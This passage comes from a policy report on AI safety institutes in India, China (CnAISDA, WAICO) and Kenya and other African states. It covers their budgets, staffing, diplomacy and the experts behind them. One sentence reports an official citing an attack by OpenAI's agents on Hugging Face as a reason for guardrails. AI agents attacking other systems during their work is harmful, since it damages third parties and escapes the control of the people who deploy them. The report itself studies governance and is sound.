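Safety gets about a fifth as much as overheads. Its ₹20.46 crore was worth roughly $2.5 million in 2024, about what Japan's institute received from a single supplementary budget, and it also has to pay for the research projects. This breakdown has no separate line for the institute, and the government drew up the mission before it decided to create an institute, so the figure is a better guide to the priorities of March 2024 than to the institute's eventual cost.

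The mission has also spent much less than planned. It spent ₹19.24 crore in 2024–25, and the government later cut the next year's budget from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) found that much of the spending went on subsidised computing, mostly for Indian generative models, and that the other pillars seemed to get little attention. By June 2026 the mission had secured more than 45,000 GPUs, so it could move quickly on things it considered urgent. General slowness therefore explains only part of the institute's delay.

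Staffing had barely begun by 2026. In January, Digital India Corporation (2026), the state company that houses the mission, advertised for an assistant manager for the Safe and Trusted pillar. In May, it advertised for the institute's first director, to be hired on contract. According to Digital India Corporation's *Director* (2026), the person would finalise the institute's scope of work, recruit its researchers and engineers, and oversee the evaluation and red-teaming of AI systems "developed and deployed in India".

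Official descriptions made the institute sound further along than it was. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it in the issue for the second half of March 2026 as already "working to build AI safety, security, and trust". Lists that count India among the countries with an institute presumably rely on such statements. But according to *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026), Sudeep Shrivastava, the mission's chief operating officer, said in October that 13 safety projects were in place and that the number would rise after the institute's "formal constitution".

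The main measurable change since the announcement is therefore an increase from eight projects to 13. At the same event, Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark". A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models, and it is one of the cheaper things a safety institute can make. Vatsa's university runs one of the mission's safety projects, so he had no obvious reason to make the programme look bad.

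### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the next AI summit in February 2026, a year after Vaishnaw's announcement. The summit would have been the natural deadline if India had wanted an institute mainly for display, but the advertisement for a director appeared three months after the event.

The summit may have made an institute less urgent. India wanted to speak for developing countries, and in 2025 Krishnan had talked of taking a leadership position on behalf of the Global South (ThePrint, *‘Y2K moment, India looking to lead the global AI race’* (2025)). Hosting the summit let India do that without any evaluators. More than 100 countries took part in seven working groups, and the organisers built the programme around the principles of "People, Planet and Progress" (Press Information Bureau (2026)). The event's title had also changed again, to the AI Impact Summit.

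Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* reports that the government counts new Indian models and about $250 billion in investment commitments among the results. India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition whose working groups are drafting standards. This gave it another place in international rule-making that did not require an institute. India is still not a member of the International Network, which Kenya has already joined.

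In April the ministry did set up two other AI bodies, a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of experts to advise them. The government's guidelines of November 2025 had recommended both (Mint's *AI governance*). Such bodies are much easier to form than a team of researchers, but these two still took five months to set up after they were recommended. Some of the advisory work that people had expected of the institute may now go to the expert committee.

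### How much of it is local

India's design is a good example of localisation as Acharya describes it, since the institute gave a more prominent name to a pillar that already had money and projects. The government kept the title that other countries used but built the institute around India's own ideas, such as the techno-legal approach and research partners spread around the country. The ministry was asking about tools for India's particular challenges three months before it announced anything, so officials adapted the model from the start rather than after a copy had failed.

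The research is less local than descriptions of it suggest. None of the eight project titles mentions an Indian language, region or social group, and machine unlearning could be studied at a university anywhere. The researchers may well be using Indian data, which a title would not show. But a safety benchmark in Hindi or Tamil would be the most obvious product of a localised institute, and Singapore's institute, which serves a far smaller population, has done more of this kind of testing.

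Another, simpler explanation for the loose design is that it was cheap. A hub that hands out projects needs no building and few staff, and the ministry could run it inside an existing programme without much negotiation with other ministries. India might have chosen the same arrangement if it had only wanted to say that it had an institute. But the mission had selected the eight projects before there was an institute to advertise, which counts against this most cynical explanation.

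Without the British example, India would probably have funded the same projects under the Safe and Trusted pillar but not created an institute. The institute gave India a name that foreign governments would recognise and someone to represent the country at their meetings. Its work therefore mostly reflects domestic priorities, while the decision to have an "AI safety institute" was influenced more by what other countries were doing.

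Indian researchers have since made a broader case for adapting the model. In 2025 the Centre for Communication Governance, at a law university in Delhi, published *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, which compared existing and planned institutes in 11 jurisdictions, from Britain and Japan to Brazil, Kenya and China. The centre warns that developing countries may not be able to replicate the existing institutes fully. They have less money and fewer seats in international safety talks, and they face risks such as bias and low digital literacy. The centre adds that richer countries' turn from safety towards innovation could leave those risks unaddressed. The study, supported by the Konrad Adenauer Stiftung, a German political foundation, came too late to influence India's announcement.

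The centre recommends including many kinds of stakeholders and using scarce resources strategically. India's hub and spokes follow this advice on paper, but they have only 0.2% of the mission's budget to work with.

### Calls for a working institute

By October 2026 Chaudhuri, who had earlier asked why India should follow any model, was calling for an Indian institute. In Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, he complained that no Indian body was dedicated to testing the models that companies release to Indian users, and that officials and executives constantly asked whether these models were safe and worked in Indian languages. The armed forces had similar questions about systems for everything from payroll to targeting. He compared the institute's importance to that of India's atomic energy commission and space agency, and warned against placing it inside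 a ministry.

His view of India's place in the world had changed less. He still wanted the country to set benchmarks for the Global South, and he feared that it would become a "rule-taker" while American, Chinese and UN bodies wrote the standards. But he now argued that India would have little influence in these forums without evidence from its own measurements. This is partly a case of learning from abroad. Chaudhuri called the British institute probably the most capable in the world, but he cited its abilities and partnerships, not proof that it had made any model safer.

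Recent incidents also strengthened the domestic case. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos model and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, as reasons for proper regulation and guardrails. Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation covering safety, deepfakes and cybersecurity, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. This is a clear shift from December 2024, when Krishnan did not want to start with regulation.

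The old argument about copying also returned after American AI companies signed a voluntary safety pact with the White House. Experts urged India to write rules for its own problems instead of adopting the American ones (Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026)). An institute with the tasks in the May advertisement could help with this, since systems "deployed in India" would include foreign models that Indians already use. To test such models before their release, however, India would need the agreement of the American developers, which even Britain has had trouble keeping.

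## China: a counterpart built outside the Western network

On 11 February 2025, twelve days after India announced its institute, a group of Chinese universities and research centres launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at a side event of the Paris summit. Its founders call it China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Britain and the United States could hardly have forced China to create one, and China was not a founding member of the International Network. But the founders clearly took the idea from the British and American institutes, so the case helps separate imitation from pressure.

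### Eight members and no staff

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) wrote the first detailed study of the association, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents, and found that the association mainly represents China in international talks on AI. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, although several of its members do.

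*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from Stanford University's DigiChina project, lists eight members. The descriptions in the table come from three sources: Singer and colleagues, IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, and Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* Elmgren and Guest worked on all three, so agreement between these sources is weaker support than it looks.

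| Member | What it is | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Provides the association's address and phone number; studies AI governance |
| Peking University | University | Researches ways to keep AI in line with human values |
| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Studies AI ethics, governance and safety |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank inside the industry ministry | Tests models for bias, violent content and "public order and morality" |
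| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Body under the same ministry | Supports industry; has little record in AI policy |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Government-backed laboratory | Develops advanced AI; brings Chinese and foreign safety researchers together |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed laboratory | Built a benchmark that covers biological, chemical and cyber weapons |
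| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Helped to organise the Paris launch |

CCID is unusual in a group with so many safety researchers. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, as it does for industry associations, or that it may be there to represent the interests of industrial development.

The association's relation to the state is unclear. In the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers wrote that research institutions had established the association with the government's support. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, later confirmed this support, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* But the government kept some distance at the launch. A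 vice-premier was leading China's delegation in Paris, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, yet the organisers' list of distinguished guests is mostly professors and does not include him.

By October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It also has no regulatory powers, which belong to bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, the internet censor. That agency runs a register of algorithms that works almost like a licensing system. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI in China have also had to assess its safety, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content. A government that wanted more testing at home could have extended these checks, so a domestic need for testing is a poor explanation for the association.

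### The earlier network and its rivals

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation, had announced a Chinese AI Safety Network in June 2024. Araujo and colleagues found that the government had little involvement in it. They could not tell whether the network had contributed to the projects on its website or whether its members would have done the work anyway. The website was only in English. Like the later association, the network brought together existing organisations and had no obvious resources of its own, but the association also had official backing, and with it the right to speak for China.

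Several groups wanted that right. Shanghai opened a local safety body in July 2024, and Beijing opened one in September with Zeng as its head. The Beijing group shortened its name to "Beijing-AISI" and hosted a meeting with the British institute in October. Elmgren and Guest thought both cities were seeking promotion to the national level. Neither city's body appears on DigiChina's list of the association's members, though Zeng is among its leading experts. A coalition allowed the government to avoid choosing one group over the others, but it left nobody clearly in charge.

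This rivalry helps explain the loose structure and perhaps the delay, since rumours of a national institute circulated for months before anything appeared. But it cannot be the original cause, because Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become China's AI safety institute, and that role was worth competing for only because other countries had already created such institutes.

The idea reached China mainly through scientists and policy experts who already knew their foreign colleagues. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, comments by Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads an advocacy group on AI risk, prompted several Chinese panellists to speak warmly of a Chinese institute. A month later two senior computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly urged China to create one and join the growing network. Singer and colleagues also credit Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council,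 China's cabinet, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. This fits DiMaggio and Powell's normative process, in which professionals bring similar ideas to different organisations, much better than it fits the example of UNESCO, which once taught governments to create science councils. No international organisation seems to have played that role in China.

The Communist Party gave these experts an opportunity in July 2024, when its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for a system to supervise AI safety. The party did not mention an institute, though some observers expected one to follow. The association has no staff, so it can hardly do the supervising.

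### Someone for foreign institutes to call

At the launch, Xue said that the association would represent China in talks and joint work with AI safety institutes around the world. It had been hard for foreign institutes to know whom to approach in China. In 2024 IAPS had to search public sources systematically to find out which Chinese bodies did comparable work. It recommended five, with different ones for evaluations, standards and international cooperation. Three of the five are now members of the association, and a fourth is a research institute at Tsinghua. The association therefore put under one name most of the organisations that foreigners had been advised to approach separately.

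Chinese officials attended the first two summits, but China did not sign the Seoul Statement. When the International Network met in San Francisco, only individual Chinese experts took part, and only in some sessions. DigiChina could not establish why the Chinese government was absent. The Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organisers may have preferred like-minded governments, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Elmgren and Guest described the same fear in November 2024, writing that it would be embarrassing to copy a Western institution in order to join a Western-led club and then be turned away.

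China did not strictly need a counterpart institute, however, since many exchanges with other countries could happen without one. The organisers had invited Kenya and Australia to San Francisco although neither had an institute. The British testers had already met the Beijing group, and Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI risks in May 2024 without any institute on the Chinese side. A single official contact makes such exchanges easier to arrange and gives the Chinese participants more authority, but it has not brought China into the International Network.

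### Real fear, limited action

Some of the association's leaders are frightened of AI, and they have said so to both Chinese and foreign audiences. At a conference in Shanghai in 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species and warned that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng has told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes Zeng's warning in a collection of encouraging statements. MIRI campaigns for strict limits on AI and had reason to pick the most alarmed experts, so the collection is poor evidence of what most Chinese experts think.

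The association's founding document reflects these fears. It proposes red lines and early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". France and India had presented their own bodies a few weeks earlier without discussing the possibility that people might lose control of advanced AI. China's association was therefore closer to Britain's original concern than either of those bodies, although it did none of the kind of testing that Britain did.

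It is harder to say how far officials share the fear. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, held a study session on AI that warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It came two months after the launch, so it may show the influence of the association's experts but cannot explain why the government backed them. An early draft of one Chinese technical standard mentioned the dangers of deceptive AI and biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version omitted long-term risks. In September 2025 the country's most influential AI standards body published a new safety framework, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) called a comprehensive account of how Chinese experts understand AI risks.

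In September 2026 Chinese policymakers still largely saw AI as a powerful technology they could govern, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). When American executives proposed slowing frontier development that month, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" (quoted in Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). Concern about catastrophe probably explains why Yao and his colleagues campaigned for a Chinese institute. It explains less well why the government agreed, because a worried government would have given them some money for testing. Singer and colleagues likewise think the government backed the institute mainly because it wanted to take part in global talks.

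### What the name and structure suggest

The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues read this as an attempt to emphasise safety abroad and growth at home. That may be right, but the organisers were not very careful with the English name, and their English report on the launch uses both orders. In a newspaper article, Fu called the body a "network", which is the literal translation of the Chinese.

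The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", as in national security or cybersecurity. Xi Jinping has long told officials to balance *anquan* with development, so the pairing would have sounded familiar and respectable to them. A body devoted to safety alone might have seemed to hold back an industry the leadership was promoting, especially three weeks after DeepSeek's success with its R1 model. The word "development" also helps China to address poorer countries. In its founding document, the association asks leading AI countries to help others with infrastructure, training and platforms for safety tests. Acharya would call the pairing of safety with development localisation, because the founders fitted a foreign idea into an existing Chinese formula.

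China spread the work among existing organisations instead of building a new agency, as Canada, France and India had done. By February 2025 the Chinese founders had several foreign models to choose from, and they chose one that was cheap and offended nobody at home.

### Work since Paris

The association has spent most of its time since the launch convening people. At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, it hosted panels with foreign experts on topics including the systemic risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify agreements. It also reissued the voluntary safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed the previous December, adding slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek had signed the first version but was missing from the second.

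Members have done the most substantial testing. During the same conference, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published a framework for managing frontier risks and an analysis of the dangers posed by Chinese and foreign models. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's free software. A Chinese laboratory was therefore using British methods, whether or not the two governments had a formal agreement.

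In July 2026 the association organised a closed-door evening meeting on frontier AI and critical infrastructure, again in Shanghai. More than 70 people attended, including conference delegates from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India. They discussed how to evaluate models, whether countries could recognise each other's safety standards, and the role of AI safety research institutions, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). Yao presented new tests from Tsinghua, and a researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a scale for rating safety capabilities. The association promised afterwards to advance research on evaluation, so it may take on more technical work, but in its second year it was still mainly a place for Chinese experts to meet foreign ones.

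### Imitation with a practical use

Coercion is the easiest explanation to reject. It requires an outside government that wants the policy, and parts of the American government wanted to keep China at a distance. Some American officials reportedly opposed inviting it to Bletchley. In March 2025, a month after the Paris launch, the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which stops American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. Britain invited China to Bletchley despite strong objections, but the invitation came with no demand that China create an institute.

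Emulation and the wish for a counterpart are harder to tell apart, because both could produce a body with a foreign-sounding description and very little capacity. A government that wants status gets most of the benefit once people know the body exists, but a point of contact is worthless if foreign institutes ignore it. If they had all refused to meet the association after Paris, a government interested in status might have kept the name and the website, while one that wanted contact would have had good reason to change its approach. Foreign delegates did come, so the government has not had to make that choice. But most of the association's activity has consisted of the contacts that a counterpart is supposed to provide.

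Concern for status also gave China a reason not to copy other countries. Elmgren and Guest noted that following a trend set by Britain and the United States would look bad for a government that wanted to lead. The association's founders waited 15 months after Bletchley and did not call it an "institute" in either language, though they kept telling foreigners that it was equivalent to one. If the government had wanted the respectability of that title, it would probably have used it.

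Competition may have played some part. Ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the Paris summit, and China risked having no say in the methods they developed together. The American retreat from AI safety in 2025 could have made creating an institute more attractive, but it did not start the process, because Chinese experts had been pressing for one since the summer of 2024.

The association is therefore best explained as imitation with a practical use. If no other country had an AI safety institute, China would have had no reason to create an equivalent, and its laboratories would have carried on with their own tests. Each new institute abroad made a Chinese one a little more useful. Simmons and colleagues would count this as diffusion, but it fits none of their four mechanisms exactly. A country can create an institute for this reason without being impressed by the British institute's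 results or prestige.

### An organisation of China's own

China has also created an international body of its own design. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) counts China among the 29. The others include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

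WAICO is an organisation of governments headquartered in Shanghai, so it rivals international groupings more than national institutes. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI governance bodies and agreements. For each one, they added scores for its emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness, and subtracted scores for its emphasis on rights and safety. They also rated how open its membership was, from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (any state can join).

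| | Principles | Openness of membership |
|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | +1.5 | 1.00 |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 |

Guey and colleagues describe WAICO as "competitive regime creation", in which states unhappy with existing institutions build new ones. Most of these researchers work at Tsinghua, the association's main base, and they scored WAICO on its founders' promises, before it had done anything. Still, the contrast with the Network is large enough to be informative. China offers membership whether or not a state shares its values, and it puts access to AI ahead of controlling risks.

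Chinese leaders have used WAICO to seek support from developing countries. Xi called it an answer to the Global South, and at the same conference he promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years. An analyst quoted in The Yeshiva World's *China’s Xi Calls For More Global Efforts To Guide AI* saw WAICO as China's reply to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition that India has joined. But joining WAICO need not mean taking China's side. Brazil, a founding member, had announced its own AI safety institute at the Paris summit.

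WAICO helps explain China's choice in Paris. China designed a new organisation and invited others to join where it wanted to lead, but assembled something existing bodies would recognise where it wanted to talk to them. Disappointment with the International Network could also have pushed China towards WAICO, but Li proposed it only five months after the association's launch, a short time to give up on joining. China seems to have pursued both approaches at once. At the Paris launch, Xue had already presented the association as a way to carry out China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, later called WAICO a "natural development" of the same initiative.

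## Kenya and its neighbours: a seat in the network, and states without an institute

Kenya became a founding member of the International Network without creating an AI safety institute, unlike China, which created a counterpart to the institutes but was not a founding member. Kenya was the only African country to join when the Network first met in November 2024, and two years later there is still no sign of a state testing body there or anywhere else in Africa. A study of only the countries that created institutes would leave out these African countries, although several had the same reasons to create one.

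### How Kenya got the last place

Kenya was the only one of the ten founders that had not signed the Seoul Statement, yet it received the last seat instead of Germany or Italy, which had both signed. The United States probably had the most say in that choice. Its Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting, according to a 2024 press release from the Commerce Department, and it became the first chair (ANSI, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024).

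American officials had good reason to want an African member, because the rest of the Network consisted of rich countries and the EU, which would have struggled to present their testing methods as global. Kenya was also a convenient partner. On 22 May 2024, the day after the Seoul launch, Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital programme there, as Segun, Adams and colleagues note in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025).

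The evidence of British involvement is thinner. Switch TV's *Ambassador Philip Thigo Named in Apolitical’s 2025 List of Global AI Governance*, a profile of Kenya's technology envoy, mentions an event on a UN resolution about safe AI that the British foreign ministry and the US State Department helped organise. The profile, whose dates are muddled, suggests that the envoy knew diplomats from both countries, but not that either government lobbied for Kenya's seat.

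Kenya could join the network without having an institute. *Kenya Leads Africa's Participation in The International AI Safety Network Launch* (Kenya Daily Monitor, 2024), a blog repost of the founders' statement, describes the members as AI safety institutes and "government mandated offices" working on safety and evaluation. Kenya's representative was the envoy, Philip Thigo, whose job is diplomacy. President William Ruto had appointed him in March 2024, the first such appointment in Africa.

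State media stressed the honour. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* calls joining a "historic step", and KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* describes the network as a "prestigious group of nations" with no other African member. Thigo argued that using AI safely requires "a robust international framework". These are reasons to join a network, but to explain why it needed its own testers, the government would more likely have pointed to a problem in Kenya.

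### A country that seeks influence abroad

American interest explains why there was a place for an African country, and Kenya's own record helps explain why Kenya got it. Segun and colleagues use the Global Index on Responsible AI, which covered government rules, government action and initiatives outside government on AI safety and reliability. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three. In its Digital Masterplan, the government had called for assurance that AI systems work safely and predictably before people use them widely. Thigo had sat on the UN secretary-general's advisory board on AI since 2023, and in June 2024 Kenya hosted a regional consultation on military AI.

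Most of Kenya's better-known diplomatic work came after the invitation and so can't have prompted it, but that work shows the same approach. In January 2026 The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, credited Kenya with helping to negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact and set up the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI. The paper explained that smaller countries have more influence in multilateral forums than in direct dealings with major powers. InterMedia, a digital policy journal, describes the envoy's post, the Network seat and the UN work together as a "masterclass in deliberate, strategic positioning".

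This influence has limits. In December 2025 Kenya led the UN Environment Assembly to its first resolution on AI and the environment. After Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates objected, negotiators removed arguably the most useful part, the references to how much water and energy AI systems consume.

Most recently, Ruto signed a statement on frontier AI on 21 September 2026, the day before the UN's annual debate of world leaders. According to Radio Generation's *Kenya joins 20 nations in demanding stronger AI safeguards* (2026), the other signatories included the leaders of Canada, Australia, the Netherlands and South Africa. The signatories want companies to test advanced systems before deployment and to let independent evaluators assess the risks. They also want governments to develop common safety standards, and UN members to consider a global institution that could verify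 compliance and bring countries together when AI systems cross agreed thresholds.

Kenya could not supply such evaluators at present, so the statement is good evidence that Ruto wants a say in the rules, but not that he plans to pay for testing. Nick Moes, who runs the AI governance non-profit The Future Society, welcomed the statement but added that governments would have to commit diplomatic, political and financial resources to it. South Africa's president signed even though the country had no seat in the Network, so a government did not have to be a member to sign.

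Most likely, Washington wanted an African member and Kenya's was the African government most visibly asking for a role. There is no sign that anyone pressed Kenya to accept. Letters between the two governments might show who approached whom, but both got something they wanted without giving up much.

### Many new bodies, but no testers

Kenya's government launched its national AI strategy in March 2025, four months after the San Francisco meeting. The launch would have been a natural moment to promise an institute, but OECD.AI's summary of the *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025–2030* does not list one among the priorities, which are infrastructure, data, research, talent, governance, investment and ethics. The strategy aims to make Kenya a regional leader in AI. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) found that the strategy's main governance concerns include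 lost jobs, the power of large platforms and "data colonialism", the fear that foreign companies will profit from Kenyan data on their own terms. A testing team like Britain's could do little about these concerns.

Kenya has since created or proposed several other AI bodies. In December 2025 Thigo opened a centre of excellence at JKUAT, a public university that describes the centre as Kenya's national AI hub. Two months later, officials discussed a centre for applied AI with a delegation from the German research ministry (Onyeagoro (2026)). On 30 June 2026 the cabinet set up a standing committee to steer the strategy and coordinate policy, according to CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*. A bill published around the same time would create an independent AI commissioner to regulate high-risk systems (EY's *Kenya publishes Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026*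 (2026)).

None of these is an AI safety institute as other countries use the term. The commissioner would be a regulator, the cabinet committee consists of politicians, and the two centres are mainly for research and innovation. One of the centres could take on testing later, as Singapore's university centre did. But Orembo (2026), who sits on the technical committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, mentions no such plan in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*. She credits Kenya with joining the Network and with a regulatory sandbox, in which the Communications Authority supervises new AI applications, but says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems. According to The Standard, the AI policy was still a draft awaiting validation in September 2026, so Kenya could still decide to create an institute.

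Money is part of the explanation. The International Science Council (2026) found that most funding for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign grants and multinational companies. A Kenyan institute would therefore probably need a foreign sponsor or have to take scarce specialists from other work. But ministers have clearly paid attention to AI, and a small institute inside JKUAT's centre need not have cost much more than the centre did.

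The terms of membership may matter as much as money. A government that wants international standing can create an institute to join the governments that have one, as Singapore's probably did, but Kenya got its place in the Network without an institute. If the Network had required a working institute within two years, Ruto's government would have had to decide whether the seat justified creating one. Without that condition, an institute would have added little to Kenya's standing, and the government could put its effort into the UN instead.

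### Exposure without institutes

The other African states got neither a seat in the network nor an institute. Segun and colleagues report that the Global Index assessed 41 African countries and found no evidence of any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability in 30 of them. Data collection ended in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, so these figures show where African governments started but not how they responded to the British example.

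African countries already faced risks from AI. Segun and colleagues describe Ghanaian criminals who use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile-money scams. OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to write comments aimed at influencing Ghana's presidential election. In Kenya's 2022 election, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tension. If exposure to risk were enough to produce an institute, some of these countries should have one by now. If the causes are purely domestic, these countries must lack something else, such as money, expertise or a group at home that presses for testing.

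Many African governments have adopted other institutions that are common elsewhere. Segun and colleagues count data protection laws in 36 of the continent's 54 countries and cybersecurity or cybercrime laws in 39. A government can pass such laws without hiring machine-learning engineers, and data rules compatible with Europe's make it easier to do business there. An AI safety institute needs those engineers and brings no comparable commercial benefit.

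The African Union, which includes every African state, adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. In it, the AU calls for technical safety standards, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and a group of experts on what AI means for peace. It has since appointed the experts. Segun and colleagues want to go further and create a single AI safety institute for the whole continent.

Their institute would test models developed in Africa, study the region's risks and help governments respond. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Africa has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, so pooling resources makes more sense than building dozens of small laboratories. They also propose an early-warning system for deepfakes and disinformation, with test sets in more than 25 African languages. They do not name a host, budget or starting date for the institute.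 An institute shared by 55 AU members would also need one of them to champion it, and Kenya, the obvious candidate, has mostly focused its diplomacy elsewhere.

### What African governments talk about

Iluobe and Selvan wanted to know how much African governments care about AI safety compared with AI's economic promise. They collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the AU. They added the AU's strategy and the national strategies or frameworks of thirteen countries, though at one point they write twelve. The collection was too small and varied for computer analysis, so they read each document in full and coded it by hand.

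They rated each strategy for its tone, its emphasis on development, its attention to safety and the depth of its implementation plans. They sorted the speakers into "development champions", who mostly promote growth, "governance advocates", who stress ethics and regulation, and "strategic balancers", who do some of both. The table gives their ratings for the ten countries whose speeches they studied.

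| Country | Attention to safety in the strategy | Attention to safety in speeches | Type of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Ghana | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium | Strategic balancer |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development champion |
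| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance advocate |
| Zambia | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development champion |
| Uganda | Not rated | Low | Development champion |

Every strategy got the top rating for its emphasis on development. Where governments did discuss safety, they mostly meant what Iluobe and Selvan call "proximate" risks, such as disinformation, privacy, bias and cybercrime. They rarely mentioned "structural" risks, such as the concentration of power in a few companies or the loss of human control over advanced systems. The British institute was created to examine risks closer to the structural kind, so African leaders who copied it would have set up a body to study problems they rarely raised.

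The ratings depend on judgement, and Iluobe and Selvan do not report checking whether other readers would have given the same ones. They also left out some documents because of language. They warn that governments tend to promise more in their strategies than they can deliver, and Ethiopia seems to be an example, since its leaders say little about the safety concerns in its strategy. Still, Morocco's government scored highest on safety in both columns and has created no institute, while Kenya scored lower and has a seat in the Network. Concern about safety is therefore a poor predictor of whether a country creates an institute or gets a seat.

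### A luxury good, or someone else's agenda?

Iluobe and Selvan see some truth in the idea that African governments treat AI safety as a luxury good, something to take up only after meeting more basic needs. A health minister without enough nurses can reasonably put off worrying about rogue AI. But Iluobe and Selvan find this explanation incomplete, because fraud and disinformation are immediate risks. They also argue that large technology firms influence what governments regard as a priority.

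The ratings give only weak support to the theory that safety is a luxury that richer countries care about more. Morocco and South Africa pay more attention to safety than Zambia does, but the strategies of Rwanda and Ethiopia, two of the poorer countries, score well above those of Egypt and Côte d'Ivoire. However, the theory is about spending, and a strategy can discuss safety without committing money to it. Spending fits the theory better, because no African government has paid for an institute, whatever its strategy says. But India planned to spend only about $2.5 million over five years on its whole safety programme, and many African governments could afford something on that scale if they wanted it badly enough.

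There is less evidence that companies pushed safety off the agenda. Iluobe and Selvan rely on a general study of how big technology firms influence AI policy, and do not show a company changing an African government's mind. A convincing example would be a government that dropped a plan for testing after a firm promised to invest. If anything, Kenya is evidence against the claim, because its government joined the Network a few months after Microsoft announced the $1 billion programme and still talks about governance more than most of its neighbours do.

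The influence of funders is easier to see. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350 million to $600 million a year that goes into AI for development. They know of no funder among these that requires an independent evaluation of the systems it pays for. They conclude that evaluation is missing for lack of paid demand, since people learn the skills once somebody pays for the work. Their organisation, Eticas, carries out such evaluations, so they have an interest in this conclusion.

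The two explanations are more compatible than they appear. A government with a handful of AI specialists can take on only a few projects, and whoever pays for the specialists' time has a large say in which ones. If the money is for farm-advice chatbots, they will build those. If that is right, outside money for safety should produce safety work in countries whose governments did not choose to fund it, and it has done so in Cape Town.

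### British and Canadian money in Cape Town

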